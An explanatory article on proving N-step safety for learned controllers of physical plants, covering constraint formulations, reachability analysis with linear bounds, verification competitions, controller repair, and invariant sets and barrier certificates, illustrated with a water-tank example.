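# N-step safety guarantees for learned controllers: verifying trajectories against learned constraints

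## Learned controllers, constraints and trajectories

An N-step safety guarantee is the claim that a physical system under automatic control, started anywhere in a given set of conditions, will not break a safety constraint during its controller's next N decisions. Engineers want such guarantees for learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, trained to do tasks such as setting pumps or switching power lines. Older controllers follow rules that a person wrote. Proving the guarantee requires a mathematical model of the physical system, and often that model, and even the constraint, are also derived from data.

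Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2026 the company announced that AI functions would be standard in CENTUM, its control system for whole plants. Version R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026, supports "AI control" (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Both announcements come from the vendor, and they are evidence that learned controllers are in use, but not that they are safe.

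### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a water tank or a power grid. At each step sensors measure the plant's state, the controller maps that state to an action, and the action together with the plant's physics produces the next state. In symbols,

$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $\pi$ the controller (a "policy" in the literature on reinforcement learning) and $F$ the dynamics. The sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ is a trajectory. The number of steps that a check covers is its horizon, N; some papers write K, H or T. If random disturbances act on the plant, $F$ gives a probability for each possible next state, and one starting state can lead to many trajectories.

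A small tank is enough to show most of the difficulties. Its state consists of a level $h$, in per cent, and a net inflow $q$, in per cent per step. At each step the level becomes $h + q$, and the controller changes $q$ by −1, 0 or +1:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + a_t, \qquad a_t \in \{-1, 0, +1\}.$$

The tank overflows when $h$ goes above 90. The controller changes the level only through the flow, so each decision first affects the level two steps later.

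Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a controller. The program tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step, such as one point whenever the tank's level is near a target. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected total reward over a run, or episode. The rule that links levels to valve settings is spread over the network's weights instead of being written down explicitly, and good performance in training doesn't show what the controller would do in a state that never came up. The controller's actions also determine which states it meets next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every single step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound over a long run.

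### What may be learned

The controller is only one of the parts that may be learned from data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a control loop in which a policy proposes an action, a world model predicts the next ten steps, and a verifier scores the predicted trajectory for risk. If the verifier finds a hard violation, the program replaces the action with a safe one. If the verdict is uncertain, a human operator decides. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. Each of the three components could be a hand-written program or a neural network.

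The world model is a dynamics model that stands in for $F$. For the tank it is one line of arithmetic. For a drone or a chemical process, the equations may be unknown or too awkward for a proof, and a network fitted to recorded data can replace them. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do this for simulated cars and drones, and their verification assumes that the network matches the dynamics exactly. A controller can perform much worse on a real plant than on the model, even when engineers have carefully calibrated the model instead of learning it from data. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a learned controller beat a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, with a supply temperature deviation of 0.9 kelvin against 1.1. In a short trial of three days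 on the real system, the learned controller's deviation was 3.5 kelvin, while the rule-based controller's was still 1.1.

The constraint model is the rule that marks states or actions as unsafe. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which a computer can check from a formula, from implicit ones, which require a trained function to judge each state and action. The tank's limit, $h \le 90$, is explicit. A constraint on combinations of pressure, temperature and flow that slowly ruin a membrane may be implicit. In their survey of robotics in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe Recovery RL, which learns from earlier data which states are risky and switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk of a violation is high. A learned constraint can be wrong even when the dynamics model is accurate.

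### Low expected cost

Papers on learned control use "safe" in at least four senses. It can mean that the expected cost over many runs is low, that the controller picks no unsafe action at a given step, that no trajectory violates the constraint within N steps, or that no trajectory ever violates it. A controller can be safe in one of these senses but not in another.

Expected cost is the most common sense in reinforcement learning. Its formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process: each step carries a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t \ge 0$, which is positive when something undesirable happens, and training has to solve

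$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

with $d$ as the budget for a whole episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the popularity of this form to convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical shape as expected reward, so a training program can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and carry on with ordinary algorithms, raising the penalty $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget.

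A policy can satisfy a limit on mean cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The penalty $\lambda$ cannot correct this because it responds only to the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost get the same correction, however differently their costs are spread.

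Tetteh and Fleming ran policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 episodes for each trained policy, and averaged the cost of the worst ten. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so they were unsafe by either measure. The clearest case of a policy that was safe only on average came from an algorithm named CPO on one task. Its mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also earned very little reward.

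A safety theorem that holds with high probability may still not bound the cost of individual trajectories. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds *expected* cost with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where the probability is over the randomness of learning. The paper states explicitly that single trajectories may exceed the budget.

There is a case in which an average does protect single runs, and an inequality in Wachi and colleagues shows where it lies. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Then

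$$\Pr[\text{some step is unsafe}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the tank spends an average of at most 0.01 steps per run above 90, then at most one run in a hundred overflows. With a budget of 25 steps, the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability is never greater than 1. With a budget of exactly zero, the probability of an overflow must be zero, because the number of steps above 90 is never negative and any positive probability of an overflow would raise the average above zero. But people estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and a hundred runs without an overflow are compatible with a small positive average. Where any violation is a catastrophe, *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes budgets above zero as "misaligned with the true safety objective", which seems right for a tank of anything toxic.

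### One step, N steps, always

Step-wise safety applies to a single decision rather than an average. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated margin of error. A similar rule for the tank might forbid the action +1 whenever the level is above 85. Such rules are useful, but they don't account for momentum. Suppose the level is 80, the inflow is 5, and the controller chooses −1, the most cautious action available, at every step. The level still rises to 85, then 89, then 92, and the tank overflows even though the controller never takes a forbidden action. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

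N-step safety requires every state along the way to be acceptable. For a set $\mathcal{S}_0$ of allowed starting states and a set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ of safe ones, it says that

$$s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } s_0 \in \mathcal{S}_0 \text{ and every } t = 1, \dots, N.$$

One unsafe trajectory from a single starting state makes the safety claim false, even if violations are rare on average or stay within a set limit. To prove the claim, a verifier computes a set containing every state the plant can reach at each step and confirms that the set contains no unsafe states.

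Wu and colleagues include both this requirement and the expected-cost constraint in one training problem, and label the cost constraint "empirically satisfied" and the N-step requirement "mathematically verified". On a simulated lane-following task, controllers from five earlier methods stayed safe over 500 steps from more than 99.9 per cent of sampled starting states, but the verifier could prove safety from all starting states for only 7 or 8 steps. The new method reached 80 verified steps, but its average reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best earlier controller. Some of the gap between 500 tested steps and 8 proved ones arises because the proof method can fail to certify a safe controller. Some of it may arise because the controllers are unsafe from some starting states. The paper truncates its percentages, so a figure of 99.9 per cent for ten million samples allows for up to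 10,000 failures.

The last sense of "safe" has no horizon, so $s_t$ must be safe for every $t \ge 0$. Most people would take the word to mean this, but N-step safety does not guarantee it. From level 80 and inflow 5, the cautious controller keeps the tank safe for two steps, but by then no action can prevent an overflow at the third. To prove safety for all time, engineers usually look for an invariant set, a set of safe states that the controlled plant never leaves once inside. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their finite horizon gives a clearly weaker guarantee than invariance would, but defend it as more practical because invariance has proved extremely hard to establish beyond the simplest dynamics.

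### Kinds of check

Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods along three axes: whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or several, and how strong a guarantee they give. (A further column in their comparison records whether a tool works on a trained policy without much adaptation.)

On the time axis, a step-wise check needs only the controller's network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Because it doesn't involve the plant, general-purpose neural network verifiers can do it, and it is the more mature approach. A multi-step check must also include the plant's dynamics. The term "multi-step" can refer to a check over a fixed horizon or over all time. Multi-step checks take far more computation and have no standard benchmarks. In the survey's table of tools, only three entries are multi-step, and only one of those is formal.

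A formal method yields a proof that covers every case the model allows. The survey grades such methods on soundness and completeness. A sound method never certifies a controller that violates the property being checked, and a complete one always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Verifying even a single decision of a common type of network is NP-hard, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many tools therefore keep soundness but leave some questions undecided.

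Probabilistic methods bound the probability of a violation rather than rule it out, which lets them handle larger networks and longer runs. Some propagate probabilities through a model of the plant. Others sample trajectories and infer a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The difference between this statistical guarantee and a formal one matters most for rare events. A proof that no trajectory overflows the tank excludes even a one-in-a-million overflow, while a sample of a thousand runs will almost certainly not contain one.

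Both kinds of guarantee apply only to the model used in the proof, unless a further argument extends them to the real system. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and they leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop, or a set of possible environments. A certificate for 50 steps covers 50 minutes if each step lasts a minute, but only five seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. It holds only for starting states in $\mathcal{S}_0$, and only against the unsafe states that someone specified or trained a network to recognise. If $F$ is a network fitted to last year's data, the certificate covers the trajectories that network predicts, which may differ from the plant's.

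## Proving safety for N steps

A proof of N-step safety has to allow for disturbances as well as for different starting states: rain falls into the tank, or a gust hits the drone. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$ and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of disturbances that the engineers have decided to cover, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, \pi(s_t), w_t)$. With disturbances included, a learned controller is N-step safe if

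$$\forall s_0 \in \mathcal{S}_0 \quad \forall w_0, \dots, w_{N-1} \in \mathcal{W} \quad \forall t \in \{1, \dots, N\}: \qquad s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}.$$

The earlier requirement must now hold for every sequence of disturbances drawn from $\mathcal{W}$, however unlikely. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside $\mathcal{W}$. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses essentially this definition but lets the unsafe set change from step to step, which covers moving obstacles. It also requires every trajectory to reach a goal, which rules out a drone that stays safe by never taking off.

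Checking one planned trajectory proves much less. Suppose the tank whose controller can change the inflow by at most 1 per step has a level of 80 and an inflow of 4. If the controller lowers the inflow by 1 at every step, the level goes to 84, 87, 89 and 90 and then stops rising, so the plan passes. But if the sensor is slightly off and the level is really 80.5, the same actions overflow the tank.

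Simulation covers more cases, but only a finite number. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) simulated a million flights of a drone past an obstacle, with a small neural network steering it along a fixed 100-step plan. The drone hit the obstacle seven times. At that rate, a test of 10,000 flights would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding no collision.

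### Reachability analysis

Since no computer can run infinitely many trajectories one by one, verifiers work with whole sets of states. The standard procedure, reachability analysis, is a loop:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for each state variable.
2. Compute a range that contains every action the controller might choose for a state in that shape.
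3. Push the states, actions and disturbances through the dynamics model, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Test whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, stop without a proof. Otherwise return to instruction 2 with the new shape, until the count reaches N.

If $g$ is one step of the controller and plant together, and $X_t$ is the set of possible states at step $t$, then the exact set of next states is $g(X_t)$. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that this set is generally intractable to compute for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers. Verifiers therefore compute a larger set, an over-approximation $\widehat{X}_{t+1} \supseteq g(\widehat{X}_t)$. If $\widehat{X}_t$ contains every state the plant can be in at step $t$, then $\widehat{X}_{t+1}$ contains every state it can be in at step $t+1$, and so on up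 to step N. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, no trajectory does within N steps, though the extra states can make this test fail even when the system is safe.

A real plant also keeps moving between the controller's decisions. A digital controller typically holds each action for a fixed time, such as a tenth of a second, and a pressure could peak and fall back during that time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore treats the controller and the plant separately. It bounds the controller's output at each decision, then carries the set of possible states forward through the differential equations until the next decision, using Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error margin attached. Early work in the field made the same division, combining existing tools for analysing networks with existing tools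 for analysing dynamical systems, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

### A false alarm

A simpler tank shows how over-approximation can go wrong. Suppose the controller now sets the net inflow directly, to $q = -0.5(h - 80)$, which fills the tank when the level $h$ is below 80 and drains it when $h$ is above 80. The level starts somewhere in [76, 84], and the tank still overflows if the level exceeds 90. The next level is $h - 0.5(h - 80) = 0.5h + 40$, so the distance to 80 halves at every step.

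The crudest way to compute the reachable set is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity by its range. For levels in [76, 84] the inflow lies in [−2, 2], and adding the two ranges gives [74, 86]. Repeating the calculation gives these sets:

| Step | True reachable set | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [76, 84] | [76, 84] |
| 1 | [78, 82] | [74, 86] |
| 2 | [79, 81] | [71, 89] |
| 3 | [79.5, 80.5] | [66.5, 93.5] |

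At step 3 the computed range passes 90, and the verifier reports a possible overflow in a tank whose level never exceeds 84. This false alarm occurs because interval arithmetic adds the level and the inflow as if they varied independently. To reach 86 after one step, the level would have to start at 84 with an inflow of +2, but the controller sets that inflow only when the level is 76. Treating the two as independent makes the half-width of the range grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step instead of halving. The naive proof fails after two steps even though this model has no disturbance, no neural network and only one state variable.

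### Linear bounds and splitting

The remedy is to track how the inflow depends on the level. If the verifier stores the formula $q = -0.5h + 40$ instead of the range [−2, 2], adding $h$ gives $0.5h + 40$, which yields the exact range [78, 82] for the first step.

A neural network is not a linear formula, but a verifier can trap it between two of them. Linear relaxation computes matrices and offsets such that, for every input $x$ in a given region,

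$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}.$$

CROWN is the best-known method of this family. All the looseness in its bounds comes from the nonlinear functions between the network's linear layers. The most common of these functions is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When $z$ lies in a range $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the usual upper bound is the line joining the two ends of the graph, $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, and the lower bound is a line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

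Suppose the tank's controller can only drain, with $q = -0.5\max(0, h-80)$, and the level again starts in [76, 84]. The true range after one step is [76, 82], but interval arithmetic gives [74, 84]. With $z = h - 80$, the ReLU lies between $\alpha z$ and $0.5z + 2$, so the next level lies between 76 and $84 - 2\alpha$. Every permitted value of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but $\alpha = 0$ gives a top level of 84, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the true value of 82. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient descent to search for good values of $\alpha$.

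Where the bounds remain too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Below 80 the drain stays shut and above 80 it follows a linear formula, so if the verifier cuts the starting range at 80, its bounds are exact on both sides. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. It bounds each piece, discards those it has proved safe, and splits the rest, either by dividing an input's range or by treating the on and off cases of a particular ReLU separately. An extension, β-CROWN, uses assumptions such as "this ReLU is on" to tighten the linear bounds. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, is among the fastest for verifying networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a dozen instances of one benchmark that α,β-CROWN proved in 2.5 to 5.7 seconds each, while three other tools took 10 to 117 seconds.

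Splitting alone is impractical for long proofs. With naive intervals on the original tank, the proof covers two steps if the starting range is left whole, three if it is split into two pieces, five with four pieces, and seven with eight. In the long run, each further step needs about 50 per cent more pieces, and a 50-step proof would need roughly 250 million, whereas linear bounds need only one. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of a drone's 12 variables produces 4,096 boxes.

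A verifier can also lose information between steps. If it draws a new box around the states at each step, the box includes the highest level combined with the highest inflow, even if the controller never lets them occur together. To avoid this, a verifier can chain N copies of the controller and the dynamics into one long function and bound it directly in terms of the starting state. Nath and colleagues note that this gives tighter sets than working one step at a time, but takes more computation. Akinwande and colleagues extend this approach to nonlinear plants with a tool called CLIPPER, which encloses each nonlinear term of the dynamics between flat-sided surfaces, relaxes these to linear bounds, and then treats them like any other part of the network. When the result is too loose, CLIPPER can refine either the controller's ReLUs or the bounds on the dynamics.

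Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability "the central obstacle". Some earlier tools analyze the controller and plant together with good precision but can't handle large networks, while others run faster but lose too much precision. Longer horizons make both problems worse because each added step makes the chain deeper. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, concludes that this build-up of error limits such tools to finite horizons, and proofs for unlimited time use a different method.

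### Verified, falsified, unknown

A failed proof leaves open whether the controller is safe. Showing that it is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that breaks the constraint. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural controllers in closed loop with a plant, therefore records each problem as verified, falsified or unknown. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how one entrant, CORA, begins with random simulations. If a run breaks the constraint, CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets before reporting a violation, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors. If no run breaks the constraint, CORA attempts a proof.

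Several of the "unknown" answers in the 2026 results were due to the tool, not the controller. In one case, a network has 50 control steps to bring a drone with 12 state variables to a set altitude and hold it there. JuliaReach returned "unknown", but CORA verified the same controller in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach verified it in just under an hour after splitting the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that vary at the start. On a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both found proofs.

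The same caution applies to the drone with seven collisions in a million flights. Nath and colleagues also computed its reachable set, found that it overlapped the obstacle, and wrote that this immediately certified the possibility of a collision. The overlap alone could have been a false alarm like the one on the tank, but the seven collisions show that a collision is possible.

### Training for a longer proof

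Loose bounds are partly a property of the controller, so one response is to train a controller that is easier to verify. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024. Their training program starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it one step at a time. In phase $k$ it divides the starting set into a grid of cells, and the verifier computes a box around the states reachable from each cell after $k$ steps. Whenever a box overlaps the unsafe set, the program adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. If the forbidden range of some variable is $[a, b]$ and the verifier's bounds are $[x_{lb}, x_{ub}]$, the penalty can be

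$$\max(x_{ub} - a,\, 0)\cdot \max(b - x_{lb},\, 0),$$

which is zero when the two ranges don't overlap. The bounds are differentiable, and gradient descent can therefore change the network in ways that pull the computed box out of the forbidden range.

Training for safety at step 20 could easily undo safety at step 5, so the program stores cells that came close to a violation at earlier steps and continues to train on them. It also reuses work from earlier verification runs. For lane following at a horizon of 20 steps, this cut the time for a short stretch of training from 186 seconds to 25. If one controller can't cover every cell, the program trains more controllers for the remaining cells, and the starting state determines which controller is used. For a drone in three dimensions, a single controller passed the check in 74.7 per cent of the cells, while a set of controllers passed in all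 of them.

The resulting controllers had safety proofs for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of flying a drone in a vertical plane, and 15 steps of flying it in three dimensions. Each drone control step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the drone proofs cover one second and 0.3 seconds of flight, respectively. The learned dynamics models were very small, with two layers of between 6 and 16 neurons each. On lane following, the controller's reward was a third lower than that of the lowest-scoring earlier controller.

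One of the earlier controllers, trained with a method called RESPO, shows how hard it is to prove safety for every starting state. It was safe in 99.9 per cent of sampled runs, and the verifier could prove 80 steps of safety for 99.8 per cent of the cells in the starting set. But the proof for the whole set covered only 7 steps, because the verifier could not prove that a handful of cells were safe at step 8. An engineer who could guarantee that the car never starts in the remaining 0.2 per cent of cells would have an 80-step proof for this controller, which also has a higher reward. The 99.9 per cent figure is truncated, so at least one sampled run did break a constraint, but it may have done so much later than step 8. It therefore doesn't show that the controller can actually break a constraint at that step.

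### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining changes the whole network and may introduce new failures while removing old ones. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions responsible for a failed proof.

Finding those decisions is the hard part, because the action that makes a violation unavoidable may come well before the violation. The tank where the controller adjusts the inflow by at most 1 is an example. If it starts again from level 80 and inflow 4, and the controller chooses 0 once and then −1 at every step, the level goes to 84, 88 and 91. The tank overflows at step 3, but the overflow is already unavoidable by step 1, because the level will reach 91 even if the controller chooses −1 from then on. Only a different first action could have prevented it.

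ReachECO runs a forward reachability analysis until a box of states fails the check, then tries other actions for that box. If none leads to safety, it moves back to the preceding box and looks for an action that keeps the plant safe for one step longer. It continues backwards until it finds a solution or reaches the starting set. Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same state, so a constraint solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all while staying close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the repair affects. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates, and that any controller it returns as certified is safe for the stated horizon, provided that the one-step sets contain all the states the plant can reach. If ReachECO finds no repair, it returns "unknown".

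The method depends on an unusual type of controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns one fixed action to each. The verifier can therefore look up each cell's action exactly and only has to over-approximate the plant. A repair assigns new actions to a short list of cells and leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else.

In a car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers. Given only the definition of a collision, it took an average of 19 seconds at the larger of two problem sizes. The controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making them safe did not reduce performance, although it had in the 2024 lane-following experiment. In a spacecraft docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers for more than 850 steps, by which point every trajectory had docked. Each controller took between 15 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes, one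 needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

The results of testing and proof differed most on a third task, steering a simulated car around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after only three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the possible collision was a rare but real danger or a false alarm. The difference may matter little to an engineer, who gets a proof either way and at worst has changed 39 cells unnecessarily.

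The three plants have only a few state variables each, and the search becomes slow when it has to go back many steps. On a smaller version of the car-following task, the repair took 163 seconds when ReachECO kept no record of states from which a collision was already unavoidable, 29 seconds when it built that record during the search, and 3 seconds when the researchers gave it the exact set of those states in advance. For a power station or a chemical plant, that set may be unknown.

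### Verification around a large planner

Generative motion planners are harder to verify. These models are similar to image generators, but they produce a robot's whole route from a picture or a written instruction. They often have millions of parameters, and Nath and colleagues put the practical limit of closed-loop verification at a few hundred neurons. When they tried to verify a 756-neuron planner directly, the computed reachable set grew without limit, even though the actual trajectories stayed close together.

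The planner proposes a route, which is then fixed. A separate controller of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it and corrects deviations. The verifier analyses only this controller, the dynamics and the fixed route, not the planner. If the reachable set stays clear of obstacles and ends inside the goal, the route goes into a library with its proof. During operation the planner suggests a new route, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. The guarantee covers the stored routes and the small controller, so it holds for any planner, even one that often proposes bad routes. In one experiment with routes from a vision-language model, following the proposals directly was safe in only 16 per cent of 50 trials, while every route in the library was provably safe from the same starting area.

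The proofs cover 100 steps, which is 5 seconds of flight for the drones and 10 seconds of driving for a wheeled robot. For the drone with 12 state variables, one proof took 36 minutes on a desktop computer. That is too slow to do during flight, so the routes have to be ready beforehand, although checking a set of stored proofs against a new arrangement of obstacles took only 0.12 seconds. Nath and colleagues also ran the method on a physical wheeled robot with routes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robot stayed inside the computed sets, which is encouraging, though the runs tested only one robot in one room.

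### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP results from July 2026 are the best available evidence of what general tools can do, since all the tools ran on the same hardware with public code. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest has 12 inputs and 6 outputs. Sasaki and colleagues describe these networks as fairly simple and note that verifiers can handle some larger networks in isolation. The competition reused all the benchmarks from 2025, and the set of verified, falsified and unknown results hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

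The problems that resisted verification have smaller networks than some that were verified. A spacecraft docking benchmark has four state variables, linear dynamics and a horizon of 40 steps, yet no tool has solved it in full, apparently because its speed limit is a nonlinear constraint that depends on the distance to the target. In CORA's attempt, the simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set grew explosively. ReachECO certified docking controllers of its own special type, but the competition's network remains unverified. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions in 10 seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

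The training method greatly affected how hard the controller was to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the organisers supplied two networks of the same size, one trained in the standard way and one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained network. An operator who will need a proof should therefore probably plan for it before training begins.

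Small differences in the model can also reverse a verification result. Three of the tools verified a single-pendulum controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its developers analysed the same network as a continuous controller. That version failed because a simulated run from one corner of the starting set did not reach the safe range in time.

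## Safety after step N

A proof of N-step safety leaves step N + 1 open, and by then the plant may be past saving.

The tank whose controller can change the net inflow by at most 1 per step can be safe for three steps and still be certain to overflow. Suppose it starts at level 81 with an inflow of 4. If the controller lowers the inflow by 1 every step, the level goes to 85, 88, 90 and 91. The first three levels are within the limit of 90, so a proof of three-step safety from this state would be correct. But no other sequence of actions lets in less water, so the tank overflows by the fourth step whatever the controller does. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) call such states "dangerous", to distinguish them from unsafe states, where the violation has already happened.

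### Repeating the check

Running the three-step check again before every action, so that the horizon moves forward with the plant, can still let the controller reach the lost state. Suppose the tank is at level 77 with an inflow of 4, and the controller proposes to hold the inflow steady. The proposal passes if some plan that begins with it stays within the limit for three steps. Holding once and then braking gives levels of 81, 85 and 88, so the proposal passes. The controller then holds the inflow, which puts the tank in the lost state, at level 81 with an inflow of 4.

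Even there the check raises no alarm, because braking still passes for three steps. The alarm comes one step later, at level 85 and inflow 3, when every plan fails. Braking at level 77 would have prevented this, because the level would have risen to 81, 84, 86 and then 87, where it stops rising.

A five-step check would have rejected the proposal. In this tank, braking takes one step per unit of inflow, so a repeated check works if its horizon is longer than the longest possible braking time. For a real plant, engineers may not know that time, or it may be longer than any horizon they can practically verify.

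Plants with random behaviour have a similar problem. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. At each step the controller can choose a harmless action or a risky one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. A program that permits any action after which careful behaviour could still keep the risk within the limit will permit the risky action at every step, because the risk is calculated each time as if only harmless actions will follow. A controller that takes the risky action four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent. Könighofer and colleagues still prefer this rule to the alternatives, because keeping track of past risks is hard to compute and tends to be too restrictive, and forbidding the risky action outright can, in other examples, leave the controller with no permitted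 action.

### Invariant sets

The trouble with the tank goes away if the check requires the plant to end up in an invariant set $\mathcal{C}$, where a suitable controller can keep it for ever. For the tank, with whole-number inflows, one such set contains every state with $h \le 90$ that also satisfies

$$h + \frac{q(q+1)}{2} \le 90 \quad \text{if } q \ge 0.$$

The fraction is the sum $q + (q-1) + \dots + 1$, the water that still flows in while the controller brakes, so the left side is the level at which the tank will peak. One braking step from $q \ge 1$ changes the level to $h + q$ and the inflow to $q - 1$, and

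$$(h+q) + \frac{(q-1)q}{2} = h + \frac{q(q+1)}{2}.$$

Braking therefore leaves the peak unchanged, and once the inflow is zero or negative, the controller can hold the inflow there so that the level never rises again. A simple controller like this one, known to keep the plant safe when it starts in a given set of states, is called a backup controller. With an inflow of 4, a state at level 77 has a peak of 87 and is inside the set, while a state at level 81 has a peak of 91 and is outside it.

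This set is as large as possible, because the controller cannot guarantee safety from any state outside it. For a model with finitely many states, Könighofer and colleagues describe a general algorithm that finds the largest invariant set by working backwards from the unsafe states. It starts with a list of those states, adds every state from which the environment can force the plant into a listed state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. On the tank, the first round adds level 90 with inflow 1, the second adds 88 with inflow 2, the third adds 85 with inflow 3, and the fourth adds 81 with inflow 4. The running time is proportional to the size of the model. Existing tools handle billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more.

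### Barrier certificates

When states are continuous, no algorithm can list them one by one, and engineers describe the set with a function instead. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ with a threshold $c$ that meets three conditions:

- $B(s) \le c$ for every allowed starting state;
- $B(s) > c$ for every unsafe state;
- if $B(s) \le c$, then $B$ is still at most $c$ one step later.

A trajectory that starts at or below the threshold can never cross it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the tank with non-negative inflows, the peak level serves as $B$, with $c = 90$. Finding $B$ is the hard part, but each condition involves at most one step of the plant, so over-approximation errors cannot build up over a long chain as they do in reachability analysis.

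One way to establish safety after step N is to train a neural network as the certificate and then check it with a verifier. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes this for a spacecraft docking with another. The task has the same kind of speed limit as the competition's docking benchmark. The researchers replaced this curved limit with a slightly stricter one made of flat pieces, which their verifier could handle.

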